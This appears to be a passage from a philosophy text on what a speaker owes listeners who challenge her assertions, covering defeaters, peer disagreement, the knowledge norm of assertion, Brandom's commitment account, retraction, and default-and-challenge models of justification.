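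A speaker should also take account of the people who don't challenge her. Suppose she is 90% confident in a claim, and each listener challenges 40% of her false claims and 20% of her true ones. Each listener who lets the claim pass then raises the odds that it is true by a third. If one person in a group of five challenges her and the other four independently let the claim pass, her confidence should rise to about 93%. If the rates are 2% and 1% instead, silence is almost no evidence, because people would rarely speak up in either case, and the single challenge should lower her confidence to about 82%.

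### When having no answer is a bad sign

A failure to answer is separate evidence from the challenge, and a speaker can assess it in the same way. She needs to compare how often people have no answer when they are right about such things and when they are wrong.

Suppose a doctor diagnoses a patient with pneumonia but can't name a single symptom or test result when asked for reasons. Doctors who get that diagnosis right can nearly always cite some evidence. If 5% of the doctors who are right would have no answer, compared with 50% of those who are wrong, a doctor who was 90% confident should drop to 47%. Hanna's silence about Canberra is different, because most people have forgotten where they learned the capitals they know. If 90% of those who are right and 95% of those who are wrong could say only "I just remember", she should drop from 90% to 89.5%. These percentages are made up, but the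 contrast doesn't depend on the exact figures. Hanna can be justified without being able to say why, and even if she knew, we would expect her to have no reasons to offer.

Bergmann's notion of a *no-reason defeater* fits this contrast. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone has such a defeater when she finds that she has no reason for a belief and it is the sort of belief that is reasonable only if she has one. Johnny, who believes that he will turn into a zombie as soon as he dies, searches for his reasons, finds none and realises that he ought to have some. The doctor is in a similar position, but Hanna isn't. (A dermatologist who recognises a rash at a glance may be closer to Hanna.)

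We learn very little from Ruth's silence after Paul's last question, because everyone who faces enough questions runs out of new reasons. How soon she runs out may be informative. If she had been unable to answer his first question, Paul could reasonably have wondered whether she had ever looked at a timetable. This explains, as line 7 could not, why some speakers seem to run out of reasons too soon.

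Paul and Ruth may also learn different things from the same failure to answer. If a speaker already knew she had no reasons, a question that exposes this gives her no new evidence, and she should have had any doubt it warrants before she spoke. If her assertion is improper now, it was already improper when she made it. The doctor's case is different if he thought he had reasons and discovered that he had none only when the patient asked.

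Aikin (2018), in *Why the Dialectical Tier is an Epistemic Animal*, describes a similar gap between speaker and listener. A listener raises objections to an expert's claim that the expert has known about for years and has good reason to discount. If she ignores them, she remains justified, but the listener sees serious defeaters and an expert too stubborn to address them. So her argument may be good without giving him what he needs to accept its conclusion.

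Aikin also distinguishes ways of answering an objection that does defeat the speaker's justification. The speaker can *restore* her original justification by defeating the objection, as Ruth would if she showed that the notice about engineering works was for last week. Or she can *re-establish* her claim on new grounds, for example by asking a guard, who confirms that the train is running tonight.

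### May a speaker ignore evidence because she already knows?

If Ruth knows that the train leaves at 23:40, perhaps she needn't listen to Paul at all. The philosopher Saul Kripke presented an argument for this sort of conclusion in a 1972 lecture, and Gilbert Harman published a version of it the following year. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Paradoxes* illustrates it with a man who knows that his car is in the car park:

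1. He knows that his car is in the car park.
2. So he knows that any evidence to the contrary is misleading, because it is evidence against something true.
3. He should disregard evidence that he knows to be misleading.
4. So he may disregard any future evidence that his car is not there.

A reliable colleague, Doug, then says he saw a car just like it being towed. By this reasoning, the man may dismiss Doug's report, then a phone call from the towing company, then the sight of the empty space.

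Harman replied that new evidence can change what a person knows. Before Doug spoke, the man knew where his car was, so he knew that a report like Doug's would be misleading. After hearing the report, he may no longer know that the car is there, in which case he no longer knows that the report is misleading. He can still be certain that *if* the car is there, Doug has misled him, but that gives him no reason to ignore Doug. Most epistemologists accept this reply.

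Some evidence is too weak to destroy knowledge. Someone who knows that a coin is fair knows that a short run of heads would be misleading evidence of bias. If she gets such a run, she still knows that the coin is fair, yet it seems dogmatic to ignore what she has seen. In the example of the five challengers, a speaker who dismissed each challenge as too weak to matter would still be 90% confident when she should be 22% confident. So she has to keep track of weak evidence even while she holds her belief.

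Kripke pointed out another gap. A quick-thinking dogmatist can avoid evidence before it can change what he knows, for example by not answering his phone. Bob Beddor argues that planning to avoid evidence in this way is irrational. He relies on the statistician I. J. Good's proof that gathering evidence maximises expected value if it takes almost no time or other resources. But listening to Paul takes time, and Ruth expects to learn nothing from his fortieth question. She may leave the bar because she is tired of him, not because she is afraid that he will mention the engineering notice.

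### Fantl on arguments one cannot fault

Suppose the challenger gives an argument, and the speaker can't find anything wrong with it. John Stuart Mill held that a person who can't refute the reasons on the other side should suspend judgement. Jeremy Fantl, in *The Limitations of the Open Mind*, thinks the speaker can sometimes keep her belief, and even her knowledge. He calls an argument "apparently flawless" if she has spent time on it, finds each step compelling and can't expose a flaw. A trick proof that 1 equals 0 can be apparently flawless, and so can Zeno's arguments that nothing moves, but nobody needs to refute Zeno to know that things move. Fantl thinks the same can be true of controversial matters, such as whether vaccines cause autism.

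Fantl argues that such arguments should not surprise us. On any controversial question, there are clever people who want to devise convincing arguments for the wrong answer, and they often use methods that a layperson can't check. So a layperson who knows the right answer should already expect that there could easily be an argument against it that she couldn't fault. If she can know the answer despite expecting this, she can often still know it after meeting such an argument. Fantl accepts Harman's reply to Kripke, but says that it concerns evidence nobody had reason to expect, like Doug's report.

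He supports this with Bayes' theorem. Let M mean that the argument is misleading and AF that it is apparently flawless to her:

P(M | AF) = P(AF | M) × P(M) ÷ P(AF)

Suppose misleading arguments of this kind seem flawless to her as often as arguments of this kind do in general. Then P(AF | M) equals P(AF), and she should be as confident as before that the argument is misleading. For example, an amateur and a statistician are both 95% sure that a statistical argument is misleading, and neither can find a flaw in it. The amateur would find no flaw in 60% of misleading arguments and 60% of the others, so she should stay at 95%. The statistician would find no flaw in 5% of the misleading ones and 90% of the others, so he should drop to about 51%. Fantl accepts the odd result that an amateur can sometimes keep knowledge that an expert would lose.

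But the amateur's evidence includes whatever evidence the argument contains, not just the fact that she can't fault it. Fantl answers with Christensen's example of someone who solves a logic puzzle and then learns that she has taken a drug that severely impairs most people's ability to solve such puzzles. Christensen thinks she should become much less confident in her answer, even if the drug hasn't affected her and the answer follows from the facts of the puzzle. Fantl concludes that an amateur should likewise set aside the details of an argument she can't reliably assess, and consider only the fact that it looks good to her, which is weak evidence. She need not set aside her own reasons, because she may be competent to assess them.

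A review of the book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews gives a different explanation of why amateurs can keep their knowledge. Suppose a layperson can't fault the logician Graham Priest's case against the law of non-contradiction, which says that a claim and its negation can't both be true. According to the review, she can still know that the law is true because she is justified in believing that most expert logicians do find fault with Priest's argument. If she had no idea what they thought, she would seem to lose that knowledge. The review adds that someone who knows much of the evidence is beyond her has no reason to think the part she understands is representative.

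The review also describes a novice and an expert who both know something and then meet an argument against it that neither can fault. The expert loses his knowledge, but on Fantl's view the novice apparently keeps hers, even though she sees him lose his. The review objects that this can't be right. In *Précis of The Limitations of the Open Mind and Replies*, Fantl (2024) answers this sort of case by saying that an amateur who learns that an expert couldn't find the flaw has gained further evidence, and may lose her knowledge as a result.

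This is a sensible answer, but it makes the amateur's knowledge depend partly on what she believes about experts, as the review says it should. It is hard to imagine a layperson knowing that vaccines don't cause autism without relying on experts. Fantl's view is more convincing where the believer has strong evidence of her own. The philosopher Alvin Plantinga imagines that a letter has gone missing from his head of department's office. He had a motive and an opportunity to steal it, and a reliable colleague says she saw him near the office. But he remembers spending the day in the woods. He can't explain his colleague's report, but his memory is strong enough to withstand it, and he doesn't need to consult an expert.

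A reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews also complains that Fantl's view encourages people to acquire knowledge and then hide from any evidence against it. Fantl accepts part of Kripke's conclusion, that people should sometimes disregard an argument because they know it is misleading. He admits that people who only think they know will misapply this principle, but says that people who only think a gun is empty will likewise misapply the principle that it is safe to fire an empty gun. That is a fair defence of the principle's truth, but the principle doesn't help someone find out whether she knows.

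Fantl's example doesn't help the doctor either. The amateur in it has strong support for her belief but can't say what is wrong with someone else's argument. When the doctor fails to name a symptom, he gives us reason to doubt that he has such support at all.

### When the other person disagrees

Someone can disagree without offering an argument. Epistemologists call two people *peers* on a question if they are about equally likely to be right about it. Suppose Paul and Ruth are peers on train times, and each is right nine times out of ten. The last train must leave at either 23:10 or 23:40, and Ruth believes it leaves at 23:40. If Paul has independently concluded that it leaves at 23:10, her confidence should fall from 90% to 50%. His answer alone should affect her slightly more than three of the selective challengers did.

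People don't always respond to peers in this way. In *Peer Disagreement and Two Principles of Rational Belief*, Everett (2015) describes a game in which he and his brother estimate square roots in their heads, and each wins about half the rounds. When their answers differ, he suspends belief until they check. But when he disagrees about philosophy with an old friend who is equally good at it, he sticks to his view. He thinks both responses are rational because people have two aims in forming beliefs. If they want to believe whatever is most probably true, they should count what their peers think as evidence. If they want to understand a subject and contribute to it, they should judge the arguments for themselves, even if this makes them less likely to be right. Philosophy and science benefit from the second policy because somebody has to develop and defend unpopular theories. This reason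 doesn't apply to Ruth, since Paul wants to catch a train.

Even philosophers who think people should usually move towards their peers' views allow exceptions. Christensen imagines two friends who work out their shares of a restaurant bill and get $43 and $45. He thinks the friend who got $43 may remain confident in some cases, because that friend can often rule out that he himself is joking, drugged or careless, but can't so easily rule this out for the other. Adam Elga points out that in most real controversies, people disagree about so many related matters that they rarely have good reason to count their opponents as peers.

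Paul hasn't named another time, and he may have no view about when the train leaves. He has asked the questions he would have asked about any claim, so Ruth is as justified in believing that it leaves at 23:40 as she was when she first told him. If she still owes him an answer, it must be because of a responsibility she took on by telling him.

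## What does a speaker take on by making an assertion?

Philosophers describe that responsibility in two main ways. Some look for a rule about when a person may assert something, and ask whether Ruth followed it when she spoke. Others hold that to assert something is to accept responsibilities that continue after the remark, such as defending the claim if someone challenges it. These approaches can lead to different judgments about a speaker who has run out of reasons, because she may have followed the rule and still be failing in her responsibilities.

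### Three rules and a forgotten source

The best-known rule is the knowledge norm, which Timothy Williamson defended in *Knowledge and Its Limits* (2000). Smith (2022), in *Two accounts of assertion*, words it as "One must: assert P only if one knows P". Its main rivals are less demanding. Under the truth rule, one must assert only what is true, and under the justified-belief rule, only what one justifiably believes. An assertion can also be rude, irrelevant or a breach of confidence, but defenders of these rules attribute such faults to more general rules of conduct.

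Hanna remembers that the capital of Australia is Canberra but not where she learned it, and she can satisfy all three rules. Her claim is true. If a person can be warranted in relying on her memory after forgetting her source, as Burge thinks, she is justified in believing it, and nothing obvious stops her from knowing it. None of the rules requires her to be able to give reasons. Her friend's question could reveal a breach only if her having no answer were good evidence that she doesn't know, and with capitals it is hardly evidence at all. (Someone who agreed with Leite might want to hear her say "I just remember" first.)

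The rules differ on other speakers. Suppose someone who has no idea of the answer confidently says "It's Canberra" and happens to be right. He satisfies the truth rule. Matthew Weiner, who defends that rule, says speakers must also follow Paul Grice's maxims of conversation, one of which forbids saying things without adequate evidence. As McKinnon (2012) points out in *Reasonable Assertions*, Weiner's rule then amounts to one of reasonable true belief. Now suppose Ruth tells someone the time of the last train after reading it from a misprinted timetable. Her belief is justified but false, so only the justified-belief rule lets her say it. Defenders of the knowledge norm usually answer that she has broken the rule but that nobody should blame her.

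Much of the case for the knowledge norm rests on lottery examples. In Smith's version, Bruce has a ticket in a large lottery, and the draw has taken place but nobody has announced the result. A friend whose only evidence is the odds tells him, "Your ticket has lost." Bruce would naturally assume that she had inside information, and he could fairly complain if he learned that she didn't. Her claim is almost certainly true, but on Williamson's view she doesn't know it. Smith replies that the justified-belief rule also rules out her assertion if the odds alone don't justify her in believing that his ticket has lost, as several theories of justification imply.

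If Bruce asks his friend why she thinks he has lost the lottery, she can say that only one of a million tickets won, whereas Hanna can say only that she remembers. Yet Hanna's assertion seems proper and the friend's doesn't, so the reasons a speaker can state are a poor guide to whether she should have made the assertion.

Knowledge also seems to be involved in an oddity that G. E. Moore discussed. "It's raining, but I don't know that it's raining" could easily be true, but there is something self-defeating about saying it. A defender of the knowledge norm can explain why:

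1. To assert the whole sentence properly, the speaker must know both halves.
2. If she knows the second half, it is true, so she doesn't know that it is raining.
3. But then she doesn't know the first half.

Smith reaches the same result from the justified-belief rule, using a principle about defeaters. If someone believes that a couch is red and then learns only that she doesn't *know* it is, she has in effect learned that something, such as a red light shining on the couch, undermines her grounds, but not what it is. So she can't be justified in believing both that the couch is red and that she doesn't know it is.

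Ruth should therefore be careful about what she concedes. If Paul gets her to say "All right, I don't know that it leaves at 23:40", she can't properly go on asserting that it does, under either of these rules. She concedes much less if she says "I can't tell you how I know". Saying "The capital is Canberra, but I can't explain how I know" is not self-defeating. Only someone who accepted line 7 of the sceptic's argument would have to treat the two admissions as equivalent.

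### "How do you know?"

In *Knowledge and the Norm of Assertion*, Turri (2016) recalls driving to hospital through heavy traffic for the birth of a baby and saying that they would be there in ten minutes. His two-year-old daughter asked how he knew. He faltered, then reassured her without answering. He was impressed that such a young child could challenge an assertion so effectively, and he thinks the challenge works because knowledge is the norm of assertion.

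Turri's argument is an inference to the best explanation. It is normally appropriate to respond to an assertion with "How do you know?", even if the assertion wasn't about the speaker. According to Turri, this is because someone who asserts a claim represents herself as satisfying the norm of assertion. If the norm is knowledge, she represents herself as knowing, and the listener is asking whether she really does. This would also explain why "Do you really know that?" is more aggressive and "You don't know that!" more aggressive still, since the listener is openly questioning or rejecting her authority to make the claim. And it would explain why "Sorry, I don't know" is an acceptable reply to a question about converting litres to quarts, which isn't a question about anybody's knowledge.

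Jonathan Kvanvig worries that this kind of argument proves too much. "Are you sure?" and "You don't even believe that" are common challenges too, so by the same reasoning the norm would be certainty, or mere belief. McKinnon sets out Turri's 2010 reply. Knowing something requires believing it and having good grounds for it, so a challenge to a speaker's belief or evidence is also a challenge to her knowledge. Challenges that demand more than knowledge are often out of place. If Mary gives John directions in the street, he shouldn't normally ask whether she is certain of them.

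McKinnon accepts that the knowledge norm can explain all this, but argues that a rule requiring good reasons can explain it equally well. Suppose Mary says that a meeting starts at four, and James asks how she knows. She says that she read a memo and saw a poster. Her answer is adequate, but it doesn't show that she knows, because it doesn't rule out the kind of case made famous by Edmund Gettier, in which someone has a justified belief that is true only by luck. In Roderick Chisholm's version, a person sees a dog disguised as a sheep and believes that there is a sheep in the meadow. There is one, but it is out of sight behind a hill. James doesn't expect Mary to rule out that sort of luck, so McKinnon concludes that he was asking for her reasons.

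This seems right about what counts as an answer, but it doesn't settle what the question presupposes. "By bus" fully answers "How did you get here?" without proving that anyone has arrived, because the question already presupposes that. Williamson holds that "How do you know?" likewise presupposes that the speaker knows, although people often ask it to cast doubt on that. McKinnon responds that in everyday speech "know" often expresses little more than confident belief. A stranger may say that she knows when the bus comes, but if someone stresses "know", she may retreat to reporting what the schedule says.

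Smith has another explanation for why people challenge assertions with "You don't know that", and it doesn't depend on the knowledge norm. Someone who challenges a claim about a couch's colour by saying "There's a red light on that couch" assumes that the speaker judged the colour by looking. "You don't know that" requires no such assumption, so it is convenient when the challenger has no idea what the speaker's grounds are. Turri also says that the knowledge norm has passed every experimental test. But Kneer and Marsili, who review the experiments in *The truth about assertion and retraction*, conclude that people don't expect speakers to make only true assertions.

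Who is right about this matters less than one might think for a speaker who has no answer. McKinnon mentions people who reliably spot forgeries but can't always explain how they do it. Such a person may know that a painting is a fake but be unable to tell a buyer how she knows. She then fails to show that she has kept the rule, but she hasn't necessarily broken it. Turri didn't answer his daughter either, and he may well have known how long the drive would take.

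### The oncologist and the space shuttle

The epistemologist Jennifer Lackey denies that knowledge is either necessary or sufficient for a proper assertion. McKinnon quotes her example of Stella, a schoolteacher who believes in creationism on faith. Stella admits that the scientific evidence is overwhelmingly against her and thinks she should teach what the evidence supports, so she tells her class that modern humans evolved from *Homo erectus*. She doesn't believe this, and therefore doesn't know it, but Lackey thinks her assertion is proper. Stella is Hanna's opposite, since she can give plenty of reasons for a claim she doesn't believe.

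To show that knowledge isn't sufficient, Lackey describes an expert who knows something only at second hand. Bird and Hills (2024) quote and criticise the case in *Expert Assertion and Knowledge*. Matilda, an oncologist with fifteen years' experience, orders scans for Derek, who has abdominal pain. The results arrive on her day off, and Nancy, a competent medical student in oncology training, reviews them. Before Derek's appointment, Nancy has time to tell Matilda only that the diagnosis is pancreatic cancer. Matilda then tells Derek flatly that he has pancreatic cancer.

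In a passage Anderson quotes in *Knowledge and Assertion*, Lackey says that Matilda knows this because it is true, she believes it, and she has good reason to trust Nancy, who is in fact reliable. But Lackey thinks Matilda shouldn't have asserted it, because an oncologist should be able to explain or justify her diagnosis at least in part. Matilda is better placed than the doctor who couldn't name a single symptom of pneumonia, whose silence was evidence that he had no grounds. She can tell Derek where her information came from, but she runs out of reasons when he asks what Nancy saw.

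Some philosophers, including Anderson, reply that Matilda doesn't know the diagnosis. Bird and Hills think she does and may assert it. They compare her with a haematologist whose laboratory sends her only the result when a blood test is straightforward, because analysing the data herself would waste time. Surely she may tell a patient that he is anaemic. During the COVID-19 pandemic, England's Chief Medical Officer, Chris Whitty, told the public much that others had worked out. If experts couldn't assert what they know only from colleagues, much of science would be improper. Lackey's view also oddly implies that Matilda could tell Derek "Nancy knows you have cancer" and agree that whatever Nancy knows is true, but could not tell him that he has cancer.

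Bird and Hills's best examples are about the space shuttle Challenger. In another of Lackey's cases, a NASA manager who has neglected his job of monitoring the shuttle testifies to a congressional committee that a failed O-ring seal caused the disaster. He is relying entirely on what a co-worker told him that morning. Bird and Hills imagine an expert advising a committee on nuclear power plant design. When a member asks for an example of an O-ring failing catastrophically, she cites Challenger, which her colleagues have studied but she hasn't. Both experts make the same claim at second hand, but only the manager seems to have done something wrong. Bird and Hills think this is because the committee invited him to use his own expertise on that question.

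They are probably right, but this is compatible with part of Lackey's complaint. Derek may have come to hear an oncologist's own judgement, and Matilda's flat statement lets him think he has heard it. If she had said "My colleague has read your scans, and it's pancreatic cancer", he would have much less to complain about. So a flat assertion can be improper when listeners reasonably expect the speaker to be able to explain it and she can't, though nobody expects this of Hanna.

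### Peirce's penalties

The American philosopher C. S. Peirce thought that every assertion exposes the speaker to a penalty if what she says isn't true. His model, as Shapiro describes it in *Commitment Accounts of Assertion*, was the affidavit, a statement that a person swears before a magistrate in order to make herself liable if it is false. The penalty for an ordinary assertion is usually just some loss of the speaker's reputation for truthfulness, but Peirce considered it "no smaller for being unnamed". This helps to explain why people believe what others tell them, since a speaker with no good grounds for a claim would be unlikely to stake her reputation on it.

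On this account, Ruth is liable if the last train turns out to leave at 23:10, but until then she can answer Paul's questions by telling him to wait and see. Shapiro imagines someone who has done some detective work and declares that he will eat his hat if the suspect isn't guilty. If somebody presents a supposed proof of the suspect's innocence, he has to explain why it fails or eat the hat, but it isn't clear that he has to give reasons to somebody who merely asks for them. Shapiro concludes that liability for being wrong doesn't explain why a speaker should have to justify what she says.

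Marsili (2024), in *The definition of assertion*, separates two parts of what a speaker takes on. *Accountability* is her liability to criticism if the claim is false. *Discursive responsibility* is her duty to show that the claim is true if someone legitimately challenges it, by whatever standards apply in the conversation. If a man says "I guess that Luca kissed Mara", we can fairly ask what makes him think so. But he can dismiss "Do you really know that?" by saying that he only thinks it likely. He couldn't do this so easily if he had simply said "Luca kissed Mara".

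### Brandom on justifying and deferring

Robert Brandom, another American philosopher, puts the duty to give reasons at the centre of his account. In *Asserting* (1983), he holds that a person who asserts something commits herself to justifying it if someone challenges it, and also licenses other people to assert it. Shapiro develops this into a formulation with two parts. When a speaker asserts a claim, then for as long as she doesn't retract it:

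- she must respond to appropriate challenges by citing some warrant for the claim, neutralising the challenge or retracting; and
- unless something defeats her authority, a hearer who makes the same claim and faces an appropriate challenge may respond that she asserted it, which passes the job of justifying it to her.

Suppose Paul tells his sister that the last train leaves at 23:40. She asks how he knows, and he says that Ruth told him. This is a proper response even though he has never seen the timetable, and if his sister wants more, she should ask Ruth. But Paul can't defer to Ruth if she has already failed to answer an appropriate challenge. So when a speaker runs out of reasons, other people may lose the right to rely on her word.

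Someone can have a duty to justify a claim without having asserted it. Shapiro adapts an example of MacFarlane's in which a spokesperson signs a contract to defend the claim that a rumour is false against all challenges. The spokesperson has a duty to argue that the rumour is false, but hasn't yet asserted that it is, and nobody can cite the contract as a reason to think the rumour false. Casey Johnson objects that the duty isn't peculiar to assertion, because people can also challenge a question ("What makes you ask?"), and the questioner must then explain or withdraw it. Shapiro replies that someone who explains why she asked a question is not giving grounds for the truth of anything she asked.

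Brandom recognises three ways of citing warrant for a claim. A speaker can infer the claim from other claims she is entitled to make, cite her own observation, or defer to another speaker. Ruth inferred the departure time from the timetable. Hanna presumably learned about Canberra from somebody, but she can't say whom, so she can't defer to that person. Her best option is to infer the claim from the fact that she remembers it and is usually right about capitals. Whether she needs to do even this depends on what counts as an appropriate challenge. Brandom counts only an incompatible assertion from someone with an equal claim to be right, whereas Marsili also counts "How do you know?"

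### Standing by a claim without an answer

MacFarlane (2005) describes a speaker who seems to be a counterexample to accounts like Brandom's. She admits that someone has given her very good reasons to doubt her claim and that she cannot answer them, but she still stands by it. MacFarlane asks whether we would stop treating her as having asserted anything. He suggests that philosophers who treat a duty to justify one's claim as part of assertion may be generalising from how people argue in seminars.

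Shapiro agrees that she has made an assertion, but doesn't think this refutes Brandom. People can fail in a duty and still have it, as when a borrower announces that she won't repay a loan. Brandom describes "bare assertions", in which a speaker takes on the commitment but disavows responsibility for justifying the claim. He thinks these must be exceptions. If speakers generally disavowed that responsibility, Paul would gain nothing by citing Ruth, because nobody would have to give his sister reasons.

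Fernando Rudy Hiller doubts that a person can take on a responsibility while disavowing it. Someone who says "I promise to come, but only if I feel like it" hasn't promised anything. Hiller imagines an employee who tells a colleague that there will be job cuts in a couple of weeks but that she won't say more, and he asks why she should count as having taken on a duty to justify her claim. Shapiro answers that a person can't promise without presenting herself as intending to do what she promises, but she can acquire a duty to justify an assertion without presenting herself as accepting that duty.

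The colleague will probably start looking for another job, and will feel entitled to complain if no cuts are made. This suggests that the employee is still liable for being wrong. It is much less clear that she still has a duty to give reasons. Shapiro could say that she has one but that confidentiality overrides it. He suggests treating other apparent exceptions the same way, or as cases in which the challenge was inappropriate. These replies make the account very hard to refute with examples, but they also mean we can't use it to judge a speaker's silence until we know which challenges are appropriate.

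MacFarlane's speaker offers nothing in support of her claim, so she differs from someone who merely can't refute an objection. On Brandom's account, a speaker can answer a challenge without rebutting it, by citing warrant for her own claim. The man in Plantinga's example can cite his clear memory of the day in the woods. Ruth also offers something in support of her claim, and Paul hasn't given her any reason to doubt it.

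### Could a rule explain the commitment?

Sanford Goldberg objects that commitment accounts leave the commitment unexplained. He thinks a rule could explain it. If everyone understands that people should assert only what they know, a speaker who asserts something presents herself as knowing it, so her listeners can rely on her, ask how she knows, and blame her if she turns out to be wrong.

Shapiro replies that this explanation assumes we already understand what makes an assertion correct, and he thinks Brandom's account can explain that. If Ruth asserts that the train leaves at 23:40 but Paul is sure it leaves at 23:10, he can't use her word to defend the later time, so from his point of view something has gone wrong with her assertion. Shapiro also doubts that Goldberg's explanation is any more fundamental, because we would still need to explain how people came to have the rule.

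Goldberg's rule also doesn't imply a duty to answer. A rule that only licensed drivers may drive doesn't require anyone to produce her licence on demand. The police may be able to demand it under a further rule, but a licensed driver who has left the card at home breaks only that further rule. Similarly, the knowledge norm makes "How do you know?" a sensible question, but it doesn't require a speaker who can't answer to retract. Hanna has the knowledge that the norm requires, even though she can't say how she knows.

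Supporters of a single rule face other problems, several of which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes in *Which Kind of Norm?* Williamson compares the norm of assertion to the rules of a game, but chess players can look up their rules and rarely disagree about them, whereas philosophers still disagree about what the rule of assertion is. MacFarlane complains that we could know the right rule and still not know what asserting is. Williamson also assumes that there is only one such rule, which Keith DeRose calls "little more than an item of faith". Others, including Gerken, think that the standard varies with the conversation. Once we drop the assumption of a single rule, we can accept both a rule about when to speak and a duty to respond to challenges afterwards, and MacFarlane has noted that the two approaches could be combined.

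### Taking back a proper assertion

Smith distinguishes two ways of taking a claim back. A speaker may indicate only that she no longer stands by it ("I might be wrong"), or she may admit that she should never have made it. He imagines shopping for furniture with Bruce. Smith sees a couch that looks red and says it is red, and Bruce tells him a red light is shining on it. Smith should now stop claiming that the couch is red. But if Bruce adds that Smith should never have said so, Smith can fairly protest that he had no way of knowing about the light. If Smith ignores Bruce and tells another friend the couch is red, he makes an assertion that he shouldn't have made.

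He argues that the knowledge norm can't explain this. The justified-belief rule explains it easily, because Smith was justified in believing that the couch was red until Bruce spoke. But if there is a red light on the couch, Smith never knew that it was red, since either it is some other colour or he was right by luck. He therefore broke the knowledge norm from the start. The argument is meant to apply generally, because it makes no sense for a speaker to say "I knew it was red, but now I don't".

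A speaker can be right to retract an assertion that was proper when she made it, though she can't sensibly describe it that way as she retracts it. Suppose Ruth knows that the train leaves at 23:40 and says so. Paul then shows her a notice about engineering work, which neither of them realises is a week old. She reasonably stops believing that the train will run, so she no longer knows when it leaves, and she retracts her claim. The next morning she learns that the notice was out of date and the train ran as usual. She can now say that she knew when it left until Paul talked her out of it. By the knowledge norm, her assertion was proper, and she was still right to retract it. Defenders of the norm can say this whenever a speaker knew something and then met misleading evidence against it. They can't say it about Smith's couch or the misprinted timetable, where they have to hold that the speaker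 broke the norm but wasn't to blame. That seems strained when the speaker had looked the time up.

On a commitment account, a speaker who can't answer an appropriate challenge may have to retract a claim even if she still knows it is true and has lost none of her justification for it. Retracting ends her duty to defend the claim, but Shapiro notes that someone who makes assertions lightly and retracts them whenever challenged may lose her authority as a source of information.

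The two approaches can therefore disagree about Ruth after Paul's last question. The three rules give her no reason to retract, because his questions haven't made her claim false or removed her justification for it. On Shapiro's formulation, she must retract if she has failed to respond to an appropriate challenge. She answered Paul twice, so she owes him a further answer only if his third question was appropriate.

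## Must a speaker answer every request for reasons?

When Paul asked his third question, why Ruth thinks the operator is reliable, she had just told him that every one of its trains she has taken left on time. She could fairly reply that she has already answered, and that he should say what is wrong with the answer. But Paul can easily fix the question by asking why she thinks those trains left on time, or what they have to do with tonight's train. Whether she then owes him more depends on whether people can oblige a speaker to defend a claim just by asking.

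### Two views of a bare challenge

Rescorla (2009), in *Epistemic and dialectical regress*, calls the two positions in this dispute *dialectical egalitarianism*, on which a speaker must defend or retract every assertion that someone challenges, and *dialectical foundationalism*, on which some assertions need no defence until the challenger offers a reason for doubt. (Fred the Foundationalist's theory is about how beliefs come to be justified, which is a different matter.)

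Suppose one person asserts a claim and another questions it without taking a side. On Rhode's definition, the claim is *privileged* if the speaker has to support or retract it when, and only when, the questioner offers support for its negation. Foundationalists think some claims are privileged, and egalitarians think none are. Rhode's example is "The sky is blue by day". If a listener just asks "Why think that?", an egalitarian will say the speaker must give a reason or take the claim back. A foundationalist who thinks the claim is privileged will say she can wait for evidence that the sky is some other colour. Both agree that she has to respond if the listener produces such evidence.

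They also agree about claims that aren't privileged, so a foundationalist can accept that Ruth had to answer Paul's first question. A single claim that needs no defence would refute egalitarianism, but a foundationalist who wants to tell speakers what to do must also say which claims are privileged. Rhode takes eight kinds of candidate from Rescorla's work: reports of one's own feelings, perceptions, past and immediate surroundings; things everyone in a particular community knows; things everyone everywhere knows; basic truths about concepts; and basic truths of logic and mathematics. Ruth's report that her trains left on time might qualify because it describes her own past, but "The operator is reliable" wouldn't. Hanna's claim about Canberra would probably qualify, at least in Australia.

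Under Rhode's definition, speakers have to answer slightly too few objections. If Paul points out that Ruth's timetable is last year's, he undercuts her claim without supporting its negation. A privileged claim would therefore need no defence against such an objection, though most foundationalists would want the speaker to respond.

### Innocent until proven guilty

Michael Williams, whose version of the trilemma appeared earlier, thinks the sceptic relies on a mistaken picture of justification. He calls it the prior grounding conception, and Cíntora and Ornelas (2013), in *Trading one Kind of Dogmatism for Another*, quote its four parts. In simpler words, they are:

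1. People have to earn justification by believing responsibly.
2. It is never responsible to believe something on inadequate grounds.
3. Grounds are evidence, meaning propositions that count in favour of the belief.
4. The believer must possess this evidence herself and use it properly.

If all this is true, Paul can always reasonably ask for more, because Ruth must also have evidence for each piece of evidence she cites.

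Williams proposes a *default and challenge* model instead. He compares it to a legal system that presumes the accused innocent, and the rival model to one that presumes him guilty. On Williams's model, a person is entitled to a belief or an assertion unless there is a suitable reason to think she isn't. The reason could be evidence that the claim is false or that she reached it unreliably, so the model covers the out-of-date timetable. Claiming to know something commits her to having reached it by a reliable method, but not to having already shown that the method is reliable. The sceptic's argument then fails at line 2, because "How do you know?" doesn't by itself oblige her to cite anything.

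Robert Brandom, who treats justifying a claim on request as part of asserting it, has a similar model. *A Regress of Justification?* (Heyndels 2019) explains that for Brandom the regress is a general threat only if speakers must demonstrate their entitlement to a claim before they count as having it. Brandom thinks people should treat many claims as "innocent until proven guilty", such as "There have been black dogs" and "I have ten fingers". He also denies that challenges have a privileged status, so if Paul asks why Ruth thinks her trains left on time, she can ask why he doubts it, and if he has no reason, she doesn't have to go on.

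Without some limit, this would protect Ruth too well. If Paul did mention the engineering notice, she could ask why he trusts it, and then why he trusts his eyesight, and he would run out of reasons just as she did. So challengers need default entitlements too, and people have to at least roughly agree on which doubts are good enough to require an answer.

J. L. Austin, an Oxford philosopher whom Cíntora and Ornelas name as an important source of this model, suggests a limit in his essay "Other Minds" (1946). Someone says there is a goldfinch in the garden and that he can tell from its red head. A listener may object that this isn't enough. Austin writes that enough "doesn't mean everything," and he thinks the listener must have some definite gap in mind, for example that woodpeckers have red heads too. If the listener can't name one when pressed, Austin thinks it is silly for him to keep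 objecting.

Ludwig Wittgenstein goes further in *On Certainty*, a set of notes from the last year and a half of his life. On Heyndels's reading, Wittgenstein thinks a reasonable doubt needs specific reasons. A man might doubt whether there is still a piano in the next room because he has heard that someone plans to move it. But if the man doubted whether the earth existed a hundred years ago, Wittgenstein says he wouldn't understand the man, because he wouldn't know what the man would still count as evidence. Heyndels imagines a retired schoolteacher who has lived in Brussels all her life but says she has always lived in Cartagena and is about to become a professional tennis player. When someone points out the Royal Palace, she calls it the university of Cartagena. People would wonder whether she understood anything they told her, rather than think she had simply made a mistake.

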